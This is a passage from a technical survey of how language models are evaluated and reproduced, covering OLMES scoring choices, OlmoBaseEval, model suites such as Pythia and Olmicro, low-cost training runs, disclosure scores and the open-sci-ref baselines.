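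Keeping the higher of two scores can bias the result slightly upward. If a model were equally good in both formulations, at about 50%, each score on 1,000 questions would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the higher of two independent scores would be about 0.9 points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because both scores come from the same questions, and it disappears when one formulation is clearly better. Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and TinyLlama scored higher with cloze in 29 of 30 cases, so for models like these the rule is nearly the same as always using cloze scoring.

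A more serious problem arises when a model learns the letter format and its score switches from one formulation to the other. OLMo-7B and its successor OLMo-7B-0424 have these MMLU scores:

| | Cloze | Letters | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 40.5 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Gain | 1.9 | 26.1 | 13.9 |

Ai2 announced the newer model in 2024 as "A 24 point improvement on MMLU". It had barely improved when measured by cloze. The OLMES figure lies between the two, but it compares a cloze score with a letter score, so a reader who takes it as a gain in knowledge will probably overestimate the gain.

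Gu and colleagues would answer that cloze scores flatten out late in training and therefore understate what the newer model knows. They regard cloze as the right test until a model has learned the letter format, and letters as the right test after that. This justifies each score, but not subtracting a cloze score from a letter score. The practical remedy is to publish both scores, as they do in an appendix, and to compare models on the same format.

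### How much does one prompt hide?

*OLMES* cites research in which changes to formatting and examples moved accuracy by up to 80%. Gu and colleagues tested three variants of their own prompt with five models on three benchmarks. One variant changed the punctuation and the final label ("Correct answer:" instead of "Answer:"), another replaced three of the five solved examples, and the third did both. The average score across the original and the three variants differed from the original score by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than one. They concluded that running all four versions was not worth four times the computation.

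This check somewhat favors the standard because the average includes the original score. The smallest model, Pythia-1B, had the largest difference. It scored 40.4% on OpenBookQA with the standard prompt and 37.6% with both changes, a drop of 2.8 points. Close rankings also changed. Gemma2-2B beat Llama-2-7B by 0.3 points on ARC-Easy with the standard prompt but lost by 1.2 with the new punctuation and label. Differences like these are about the size of the standard errors, so one prompt is enough to separate models that are several points apart, but not small models with close scores.

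Letter scores also depend on the order of the options, since some models prefer a particular letter. Gu and colleagues decided against testing every rotation of the options because it would take too much computation. They rely instead on the cloze score, which rates each answer separately and so doesn't depend on the order. If a weak model nearly always answers B, its letter score will be low and OLMES will use its cloze score.

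### OlmoBaseEval

Most documented use of OLMES is by Ai2. The report on its second generation of models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives OLMES scores for the OLMo 2 base models and their competitors. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) describes the standard as the basis for evaluating its open models and introduces a tool built on it. The tool adds a standard error and the smallest difference a test can reliably detect, and compares two checkpoints question by question. Outside Ai2, HCAI-Lab's *OLMES Evaluations* gives the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's answer to every question, in a collection that also covers SmolLM3-3B.

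Within about a year and a half, the developers of Ai2's next models had changed several of the recommendations Gu and colleagues made in 2024, although Gu and colleagues had not expected to revise them soon. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a larger set of tests called OlmoBaseEval, which has 43 benchmarks, compared with 11 in the OLMo 2 version of OLMES. The additions include mathematics, programming and medicine. They designed OlmoBaseEval for choosing between training recipes using small runs of at most one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

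On many benchmarks such small models score near chance, so accuracy can't show which recipe is better. For these runs Ettinger and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln P(a_{\text{correct}} \mid q)}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes in } a_{\text{correct}}}$$

In the whale example, "a layer of blubber" has a log-probability of −7.0 and 19 bytes, which gives 0.53 bits per byte. If further training raises the log-probability to −6.0, the figure improves to 0.46. Accuracy without a length correction would not change, because "fur" would still score higher at −3.0. For mathematics and programming, the software measures how well the model predicts a solution written by a person or, for some programming languages, by another model, instead of having it solve the problem.

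Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this idea. They define the signal of a benchmark as the largest difference between any two models of the same scale, and the noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. A benchmark is useful when the first is much larger than the second. They also took pairs of training datasets and counted how often models with 150 million parameters ranked them the same way as models with one billion:

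| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, accuracy | Same ranking, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 93% |
| Minerva MATH | Not given | Not given | 51% | 90% |

On GSM8K, the accuracy of small models predicted the ranking at larger sizes no better than chance. Bits per byte made the ranking more consistent on 90% of all benchmarks. This shows that a ranking in bits per byte carries over from one size to the next, but not that the model that best predicts written solutions will also solve the most problems. Ettinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across models and found that the rankings generally agree.

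For larger models, OlmoBaseEval uses one fixed formulation per benchmark, letters for ARC and MMLU and cloze for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, instead of choosing the better score. This is a sensible change because a score that mixes the two formulations also mixes two rankings. When Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 70 open-weight models, the cloze tests fell in with the tests in which a model writes its answer, while the letter tests ranked the models differently.

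They also went back to the full question sets where these exist, because the samples of 1,000 were too noisy. They dropped BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no" from one checkpoint to the next. They fixed the version of vLLM, but used 0.9.0.1 during development and 0.11.0 for the published scores.

Ai2 distributes the new tests in the same code repository as the old standard. A paper that reports "OLMES scores" in 2026 therefore has to state which set of tests and which version it used, as users of the harness do.

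### Training to the test

Developers who tuned their models to the Open LLM Leaderboard's separator characters could also tune them to OLMES, because its exact prompts and solved examples are public. Some of this tuning would be easy to detect, since a model tuned to one exact prompt should lose points when the punctuation changes. None of the five models in the prompt check lost more than three points.

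Developers can choose training data to suit the benchmarks without any bad intent, and this is harder to detect. Ettinger and colleagues searched for the mixture of web pages, papers and code that gave the best OlmoBaseEval scores in small runs. For a later stage of training, they also created synthetic problems modeled on MATH, one of the benchmarks, with 100 new problems for each existing one. They note that these gave the largest gains per token on mathematics but lowered MMLU scores.

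Ai2's main safeguard is a set of held-out benchmarks that its developers do not look at while making decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes this practice, reports that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to the held-out ones, and recommends that every developer state which benchmarks were used for development and which were held out. The held-out set for Olmo 3 has four benchmarks, which the team did not run until after the release.

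The results allow a rough check. The development score for mathematics averages GSM8K, a variant of GSM8K, and MATH. The held-out mathematics test is DeepMind Math:

| Model | Development score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67.2 | 47.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 54.7 | 23.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 41.7 | 16.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 41.5 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 24.1 |
| Gaperon 8B | 16.9 | 34.1 |

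Olmo 3 beats its predecessor on both the development benchmarks and the held-out test, so it has improved. But its lead of almost 18 points over Llama 3.1 8B disappears on the held-out test, where Gaperon, far behind Olmo 3 on the development benchmarks, is ten points ahead of it. In programming, Olmo 3 keeps its lead over Llama, scoring 30.7 against 21.2 in development and 17.1 against 9.1 on the held-out test.

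The mathematics result could mean that the training data suited GSM8K and MATH better than mathematics in general. It could also mean that DeepMind Math measures a different skill, or that some competitors' training data resembled DeepMind Math. One held-out benchmark per subject isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use, because the developers of the next Olmo model now know how this one scored.

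## From Pythia to Olmicro: model suites released with configurations, data and checkpoints

A written standard such as OLMES specifies how to test a base model, but repeating the training also requires the training text in its original order, the code and every setting. A model suite includes these for a series of models of different sizes trained with one recipe, along with many checkpoints saved during training. Other researchers can use the suite to study how models change with size or during training without paying for the runs.

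### Pythia

EleutherAI released Pythia, one of the most widely used suites, in 2023. It now has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile, a curated collection of English documents, and each model read the same text in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps, each with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

$$143{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \approx 300 \text{ billion tokens}$$

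EleutherAI trained the Pythia models for just under one pass through the Pile (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, 2026). It also trained a parallel set on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. That copy has 207 billion tokens, so training made about one and a half passes through it.

Someone rebuilding the data has to cut the text into sequences of 2,049 tokens, not 2,048, because the model predicts the next token at every position and the last position needs one more token as its target. Cutting every 2,048 tokens would shift the boundaries of all later sequences, and the rebuilt model would train on different batches.

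EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. All the models use the same batch size, so each has trained on 42 billion tokens by step 20,000.

EleutherAI had to train the Pythia suite twice to give every model the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. In the first version, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches twice as large as the others, so they read the same amount of text in half as many steps. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the two largest. A difference between a small and a large model could therefore have come from the batch size or the schedule. In April 2023 EleutherAI released the retrained models and added checkpoints from the first 512 steps.

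### Ten runs of the same recipe

Pythia has one run per size, so it can't be used alone to measure how much a result depends on chance. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and keeps EleutherAI's code, hyperparameters and data. Including the original, there are now ten runs for each of these sizes.

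Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the batches, so the runs don't separate the two effects. EleutherAI's training code shuffles whole documents, joins them and then cuts the result into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled and tokenized text for every seed, so others don't have to recreate it.

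They tested the models on eight benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness. Accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of each size. This consistency is not very informative on four benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, because every model scored about as well as random guessing. On the other four (ARC-Easy, SciQ, PIQA and LAMBADA), the models scored above chance, and the larger ones scored highest.

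Two runs with the same accuracy can still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two runs answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

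| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 380 |
| Only run A right | 120 |
| Only run B right | 120 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 245 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 135 |

Both runs have an accuracy of exactly 50%. They agree on 625 questions. If each run picks the four letters equally often, we expect them to agree on 250 by chance, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5.

Van der Wal and colleagues found about the same level on ARC-Easy and SciQ when they compared each new seed with the original run. If the real models spread their answers evenly, two runs of the same recipe gave different answers to more than a third of the four-option questions.

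Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models began to do better than guessing, and fell to 0.5 by around step 10,000. This is probably because models first learn how common each word is, which hardly differs between runs, and only later learn things that depend on the order of the text. But the runs stayed similar internally. Small classifiers trained to read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states gave much the same results for every seed.

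Accuracy also dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 for all sizes but the largest, and it dropped most in the smallest models. The final checkpoint of a very small model is therefore not always its best, and a reproduction that stops early could score higher than the original.

Two runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4). Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. That rule would flag a few ordinary runs by chance, and they acknowledge that a formal test would need more benchmarks. The better evidence is that the training loss jumped suddenly in these two runs and in no others.

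### Judging a reproduction by one run

Suppose one group publishes a score from a single run, and another group repeats the recipe once with a different seed. Both scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation between seeds is *s* and each group averages *n* runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For the noisiest datasets in *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between runs, *s*, was two points. If each group does one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of up to about 5.5 points would be unsurprising even if the second group did everything right. Three runs each would reduce that range to 3.2 points.

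Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, so a group that trains only one model might get an outlier and wrongly blame its own code. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate well, and the true share could be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Publishing the loss curve helps because readers can see whether the loss jumped.

A single run can also hide a real improvement. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared five published language-model changes in one small model, using the same data and training budget, and repeated selected combinations with a second seed. The repeated runs showed benefits that had been classed as noise in an initial statistical estimate.

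Given the kappa results, if a second run reaches the same average accuracy, the recipe probably works as described, but findings about particular questions, or about what one model has memorized, may hold only for one run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, that safety test results from one run may not hold for another run of the same recipe.

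### Olmicro

By 2026 Pythia had become dated. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, and none of its models can process more than 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2's technical report on a successor, as summarized in 9bow's *Olmicro* (2026) on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains why newer small models were a poor replacement. Most of their developers publish only the final weights. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were also trained partly on the output of larger models, so a difference between two sizes may come from the teacher model. Strong open-recipe families such as Olmo 3 and Marin start at seven billion parameters or more, which makes repeated pretraining expensive.

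On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five share a recipe with three stages: pretraining, training on 100 billion tokens of curated text, and training on another 100 billion tokens to extend the maximum input to 64,000 tokens. In every model, four of every five layers are recurrent and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. The rest use attention, the standard method, which looks back at every earlier token and needs more memory as the text grows.

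| | 275M | 450M | 810M | 1.4B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 423 billion | 754 billion | 1.42 trillion | 2.59 trillion | 5.07 trillion |
| Tokens in all three stages | 623 billion | 954 billion | 1.62 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 5.27 trillion |
| Share of tokens in the last two stages | 32% | 21% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Estimated days on one eight-GPU machine | 1.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 28 | 103 |

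The training times are calculated for NVIDIA B300 GPUs running at half their theoretical speed. They agree fairly well with Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which gives pretraining times of about a day on one machine for the smallest model and about a week on 16 machines (112 machine-days) for the largest.

Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, the data, the code, the training logs and the test results. It also promises the "full training state" on its *Olmicro* collection page. Most optimizers keep running averages of past updates, so continuing a run exactly where it stopped requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

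Olmicro's recipe also makes it easier to experiment with one stage at a time. The learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from the weights alone with a fresh optimizer, whereas Olmo 3 carries the optimizer's state from one stage to the next. A researcher can therefore try a different second stage from any pretraining checkpoint without reproducing the optimizer's state.

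### Equal tokens or equal tokens per parameter

Pythia trained every model size on the same 300 billion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model, roughly 1,000 times the Chinchilla ratio, and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter model, just above the ratio. Ai2 instead trained each Olmicro model on 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, excluding embeddings, which is about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Each step up in Olmicro size takes about three times as much computation because both the model and its token budget grow.

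The two designs suit different questions. With Pythia, a researcher can check whether a large model memorizes a given passage that a small model forgets, because both have read it at the same step. But when their final scores are compared, the small model has had much more training relative to its size. Olmicro's models are closer to equally well trained, but their scores reflect the combined effect of size and data, and researchers can't separate the two using the suite alone.

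The intermediate checkpoints only partly fix this. Someone could compare the finished 275M model with the 2.7B model after the same 423 billion tokens, but by then only the small model's learning rate has fallen to zero, and models usually improve as the rate falls. The last two stages also complicate the comparison because they have a fixed length, which is a third of the smallest model's training but only 4% of the largest model's.

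The ratio of 2,000 tokens per parameter also limits the suite to models of about three billion parameters, because Ai2 had about six trillion tokens of pretraining text.

### The near tie with SmolLM3 and the forecast

On OlmoBaseEval, Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 and SmolLM3 3B averages 56.7, according to Ai2. Olmicro trained on less than half as many tokens (5.27 trillion against 11.2 trillion). Of the models whose training computation Ai2 could estimate, only Falcon-H1 scored higher with a similar amount.

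According to 9bow, the technical report gives slightly different numbers for the same comparison, 56.6 and 56.9. Such discrepancies are common when a team re-runs its tests or rounds at a different step, and the gap between the two models is too small in either set of numbers to rank them from one run each. The average also hides larger differences between subjects. Olmicro 2.7B is behind Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and programming.

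Ai2 then tested whether small models can predict the score of a larger one. It fitted a line to the four smaller models,

$$\text{score} = a + b \ln(\text{parameters}),$$

and extended it to 2.7 billion parameters. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score. The average score is 27.4 for the smallest model and 56.5 for the largest, which comes to about 8.8 points per doubling in size. Going from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters should therefore add a little over eight points, so an error of 0.3 is small.

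The forecast covers less than one doubling beyond the data, and Ai2 published it together with the result. The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, since at 8.8 points per doubling it would pass 100 at around 80 billion parameters. Within the range of the suite, however, the forecast is useful because a researcher can train the four smaller sizes with a changed recipe and reasonably estimate its effect at 2.7 billion parameters. This takes about 41 machine-days, instead of 144 for all five sizes.

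Each size has only one run, as in the original Pythia, so readers can't tell from the suite how much of an error that small is due to chance. Others could run more seeds of the smallest model, since ten would take about ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

### Recipes without weights

The Olmicro release is nearly complete, but Ai2 also trained the models further to reason about mathematics, and the 2.7B model reached 77.3% on MATH500. The release included neither the resulting models nor the code for this later training, so outsiders can inspect the base model but not the one that produced the score.

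*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) is a larger example. While at Meta, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each. Sixteen were Transformers, the standard architecture, and 48 were linear models, which use only recurrent layers of the kind in Olmicro. The recipes, code and results for all 64 are public, but the weights are public only for the 16 Transformers.

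Anyone can check some findings by downloading the released models and testing them again. One such finding concerns Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. In all four combinations of model size and token budget, the worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them in average score over 13 benchmarks.

Another finding is that linear models match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks but can't reliably recall a birth year from a short text with 500 unrelated tokens in it. To check that independently, a group has to train a linear model itself. An 8B run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000, so repeating all twelve linear runs of that size would cost about $1.2 million. A single 1.3B run would be a more realistic test, at about $16,000 if the cost falls in proportion to size.

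Price is also why Allen-Zhu didn't repeat runs with different seeds. He instead trained each configuration at its two or three best learning rates, reasoning that this tests both whether a result is stable and whether the rate was well chosen. The summary tables report the best score for each task, which raises every model's results a little, and more for models with three attempts than for those with two. Only linear models had three, so this advantage can't explain their failure at recall. An appendix lists every run separately for readers who prefer a stricter comparison.

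Allen-Zhu also warns that small runs can hide differences between architectures. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, most differences disappeared once every model was carefully tuned, and seed noise hid the gains from Canon layers. Dataset comparisons, as in *DataDecide*, can still work at that scale because some datasets are much better than others, but a one-point gain from a new architecture may not be detectable.

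Some results on seeds have been published without weights or intermediate checkpoints. Before *PolyPythias*, Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models with different initial weights and analyzed 21 checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues note that these checkpoints remained unavailable, so other researchers could not use them to study new questions.

### Puro-2B

A group with a complete recipe still needs to be able to afford the run. Luo and colleagues designed the two-billion-parameter Puro-2B to be cheap to reproduce. They trained it on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards and did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which is faster but less precise.

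| | GPUs | Tokens | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 24 | 439 billion | 10.4 | $1,840 |
| Second phase | 96 | 960 billion | 7.2 | $5,050 |
| Total | | 1.4 trillion | 17.6 | $6,890 |

In the second phase, they trained on text in roughly increasing order of quality, then averaged six late checkpoints to get the final model. A cheaper version, which used half as many tokens in the second phase and put them in random order, cost $4,370. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was higher than that of Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024. The $6,890 version came close to the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B.

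By the estimate given earlier, repeating SmolLM3-3B would cost about 100 times as much. Most of that gap comes from scale, since SmolLM3 has 1.5 times as many parameters and trained on eight times as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of about 12. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from the other run's cheaper hardware and more efficient training.

The dollar figures are what it would cost to rent the GPUs for the final run at about 31 cents per GPU-hour. They aren't what the group paid, because an investment company, Yanfu Investments, provided GPUs. The two phases account for all 22,514 GPU-hours, so the total excludes the smaller experiments for choosing the data. A group would need such experiments to develop its own recipe, but not to repeat the run.

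The release includes ten versions of the model, the data or instructions for rebuilding it, and the code for data preparation and training. Some of the datasets have their own licenses, which may restrict how others can use them. The low price depends on software changes for the RTX 5090 and its 8-bit format, so someone with other hardware could follow the recipe but would have to work out the cost again.

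### Disclosure from one release to the next

People who can't find a detail in the report on a new model often look for it in the report on the previous one. Ul Islam and Zaman tested how well that works by following ten families of models through successive releases. They scored each release on the 24 disclosure requirements described earlier:

| Family | Scores in order of release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
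| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |

From one release to the next, scores fell in 11 of 24 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Counted by individual requirement, developers began to meet 28 and stopped meeting 38.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3's documentation gained credit for describing web crawling, the mix of subject areas and the hardware. It lost credit on the computation used in the final run, the provider of that computation, and the other models that OLMo 3's development depended on.

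The scoring rules partly explain the losses. Ul Islam and Zaman counted information from an earlier report only if the later one explicitly stated that it still applied, so a developer who kept the same data pipeline without mentioning it would lose the points. This is strict, but someone trying to reproduce the newer model can't know whether the old description still holds. The scores also involve some judgment. ChatGPT drafted them and both researchers checked every entry, but the second researcher started from the first one's records, so there is no measure of how often two independent readers would have agreed.

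The total also counts items that matter little for rerunning a model, such as naming the computing provider. All 14 open-source releases met the requirements on training code and on data that others can rebuild, and none of the 27 open-weight releases met either.

Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, repeated the first two stages of Olmo 3's training at Google, using different software and Google's own processors instead of GPUs. Ai2 is also in the byline, so the work was not fully independent. The researchers started from Ai2's untrained initial weights and checked that both programs computed nearly the same thing. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, the two programs gave the same most probable next token 98.75% of the time.

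Over the 5.9 trillion tokens of the first stage, the loss closely followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level, even though the team had simplified the learning-rate schedule and used the public version of the data mix. The loss also stayed close to Ai2's curve in a shorter run of 50,000 steps that the team started from its own random weights, which suggests that the match didn't depend on copying Ai2's initial weights.

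At one stage, the reproduction appeared to do better than the original because a bug in the data loader had led the model to memorize training text. Memorization lowers training loss, so the training curve alone made the faulty run look like an improvement. The team found the bug by testing the model on held-out text.

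## Open-sci-ref: matching another group's reference run

Amirkhanyan and colleagues could compare their Olmo 3 run with Ai2's loss curve throughout training. A group that builds a new training setup usually has less to compare against, often just another lab's finished model and a list of settings. It can still train a model of the same size on the same dataset and check that it does about as well as the other lab's model on the same tests. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) did this with two models from Hugging Face in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*.

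The open-sci collective and OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project, jointly released reference baselines, which are models trained on well-known datasets with one documented recipe, so that other groups could compare a new dataset or method with them. A poorly tuned baseline makes whatever is compared with it look better than it is, so they first needed evidence that their recipe was sound. OpenEuroLLM (2025) expects that other groups can also use the baselines to check their own training runs.

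### The two setups

For Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a report on a web dataset of the same name, the company had trained identical models on different datasets so that only the data could explain a gap in scores. Nezhurina and colleagues chose the models trained on C4, an older collection of filtered web pages, and on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives most of the settings in the Hugging Face column:

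| | Hugging Face | Open-sci-ref |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.71 billion | 1.71 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 24 |
| Training tokens | 350 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2 | GPT-NeoX-20B |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Batch size | 2.1 million tokens | 4.1 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| Warmup | 500 steps | 25,000 steps |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.05 |
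| Training software | nanotron | Megatron-LM |

(Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.) The reported parameter count also varies. Hugging Face's *Model Card for HuggingFaceFW/ablation-model-fineweb-edu* gives 1.82 billion parameters for the same model. The difference is about the size of the embedding table, which the model uses both to read tokens and to predict them, so the larger figure probably counts the table twice.

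Both models follow the Llama architecture, but open-sci-ref adds a bias (a trainable constant) to every linear layer, because models with 1.3 billion parameters did worse without biases in 50-billion-token tests. It also uses QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that the attention layers compare and makes training more stable.

### Tuning the learning rate

Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the recipe on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of C4 or FineWeb-Edu, and chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out text. They started with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises during warmup and then falls along a curve until the end of the run. They adjusted it until their results matched Hugging Face's models.

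They then switched to a schedule called WSD (warmup, stable, decay), which keeps the learning rate constant after the warmup and lowers it to zero in a straight line over the last 20% of the run. They tuned this until it did at least as well as cosine. These are the settings they published:

| Schedule | Tokens | Batch, million tokens | Steps | Peak learning rate | Warmup steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
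| Cosine | 50 billion | 2.65 | 18,839 | 0.003 | 6,000 |
| Cosine | 50 billion | 4.03 | 12,406 | 0.006 | 1,000 |
| Cosine | 300 billion | 2.09 | 143,052 | 0.003 | 5,000 |
| WSD | 50 billion | 2.65 | 18,839 | 0.002 | 6,000 |
| WSD | 50 billion | 4.12 | 11,921 | 0.004 | 1,000 |
| WSD | 300 billion | 2.09 | 143,052 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| WSD | 300 billion | 4.12 | 72,661 | 0.004 | 25,000 |
| WSD | 1 trillion | 4.12 | 242,204 | 0.004 | 25,000 |

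The reference runs use the settings in the last two rows. In the 300-billion-token run, the warmup takes 34% of the steps and the final decay 20%, so the learning rate is at its peak for less than half of the run. The long warmup improved results at 300 billion tokens and above.

A cosine schedule requires the length of the run in advance. With WSD, a researcher can take any checkpoint from the stable phase and either continue training or lower the learning rate to finish early. But scores jump once the rate starts to fall, at 240 billion tokens in the 300-billion-token runs, so a checkpoint from before that point will score lower than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

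### The comparison with Hugging Face's models

Nezhurina and colleagues ran the four models through the LM Evaluation Harness. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and LAMBADA for the last word of a passage:

| Benchmark | C4, Hugging Face | C4, open-sci-ref | FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face | FineWeb-Edu, open-sci-ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
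| ARC-Challenge | 32 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| ARC-Easy | 66 | 67 | 77 | 75 |
| HellaSwag | 64 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| MMLU | 25 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| COPA | 74 | 81 | 78 | 76 |
| LAMBADA | 56 | 59 | 50 | 52 |
| WinoGrande | 58 | 63 | 58 | 61 |
| OpenBookQA | 30 | 40 | 37 | 42 |
| Average | 50.6 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 54.9 |

They concluded that their recipe was well tuned, since it matched or beat Hugging Face's with 50 billion fewer tokens. On C4, open-sci-ref is ahead on all eight benchmarks, which supports this conclusion.

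The FineWeb-Edu result is close to a tie. Without OpenBookQA, the averages are 56.6 for Hugging Face and 56.7 for open-sci-ref. On the first five benchmarks in the table, Hugging Face leads 57.6 to 56.8. Each model comes from a single run, and a change of seed can easily produce a 0.8-point difference.

Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced the level of Hugging Face's scores but not the difference between the datasets, which Hugging Face had trained its models to measure. FineWeb-Edu beats C4 by 3.5 points in Hugging Face's runs but by only 0.1 in open-sci-ref's, a discrepancy the averages don't show.

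The comparison works best as a test for serious mistakes. Most of the settings differ, so it is neither a reproduction nor a strict replication. A fault that lowered scores by ten points would have shown up, but one that lowered them by two could have gone unnoticed if QK-Norm or the longer context window raised them by two. The tuning weakens the test somewhat, since Nezhurina and colleagues adjusted their first recipe until it matched the target. But they tuned a smaller model on one-sixth of the tokens and selected by loss, so the benchmark scores at 1.7 billion parameters still provided some new evidence.

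The comparison depended on Hugging Face's released weights. Hugging Face had tested its models with its own library, lighteval, without solved examples and with MMLU prompts designed to give a clearer signal for small models. Its published MMLU scores for models of this size are mostly above 30%, while the FineWeb-Edu model scores 25% in the harness, which is no better than guessing. Someone who compared open-sci-ref's harness scores with Hugging Face's published ones would have looked for a fault in the training.

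### New scores under the same name

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, published an updated set of models. The new scores, averaged over 11 benchmarks, differ from the old ones for models with the same size, dataset and token budget:

| Training data | Version 0.01 | Version 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 300 billion tokens | 55 | 57 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1 trillion | 56 | 60 |
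| DCLM, 1 trillion | 57 | 64 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ, 1 trillion | 66 | 67 |

Between the two versions, the DCLM model's score rose from 24% to 40% on MMLU and from 19% to 47% on CommonsenseQA. Scores for other labs' models did not change, so new weights are a more likely explanation than a change in the tests. The published learning-rate settings are also the same. One documented change is that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, went from 0.1 to 0, but the group saw no relevant difference when it tested dropout separately. A paper that compares its model with "the open-sci-ref DCLM baseline" therefore needs to say which version it means.

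The new FineWeb-Edu model gives open-sci-ref a clearer lead over Hugging Face, at 57.5 to 54.1 on the eight benchmarks above. The published comparison in version 0.02 is harder to check because its table labels all four averages as covering 11 benchmarks, although three of them are identical to the eight-benchmark averages from version 0.01.

### A common axis for training compute

Models of the same size can differ enormously in how much computation went into training them. To compare them, Nezhurina and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a run:

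$$C = 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. For 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.06 \times 10^{21}$$

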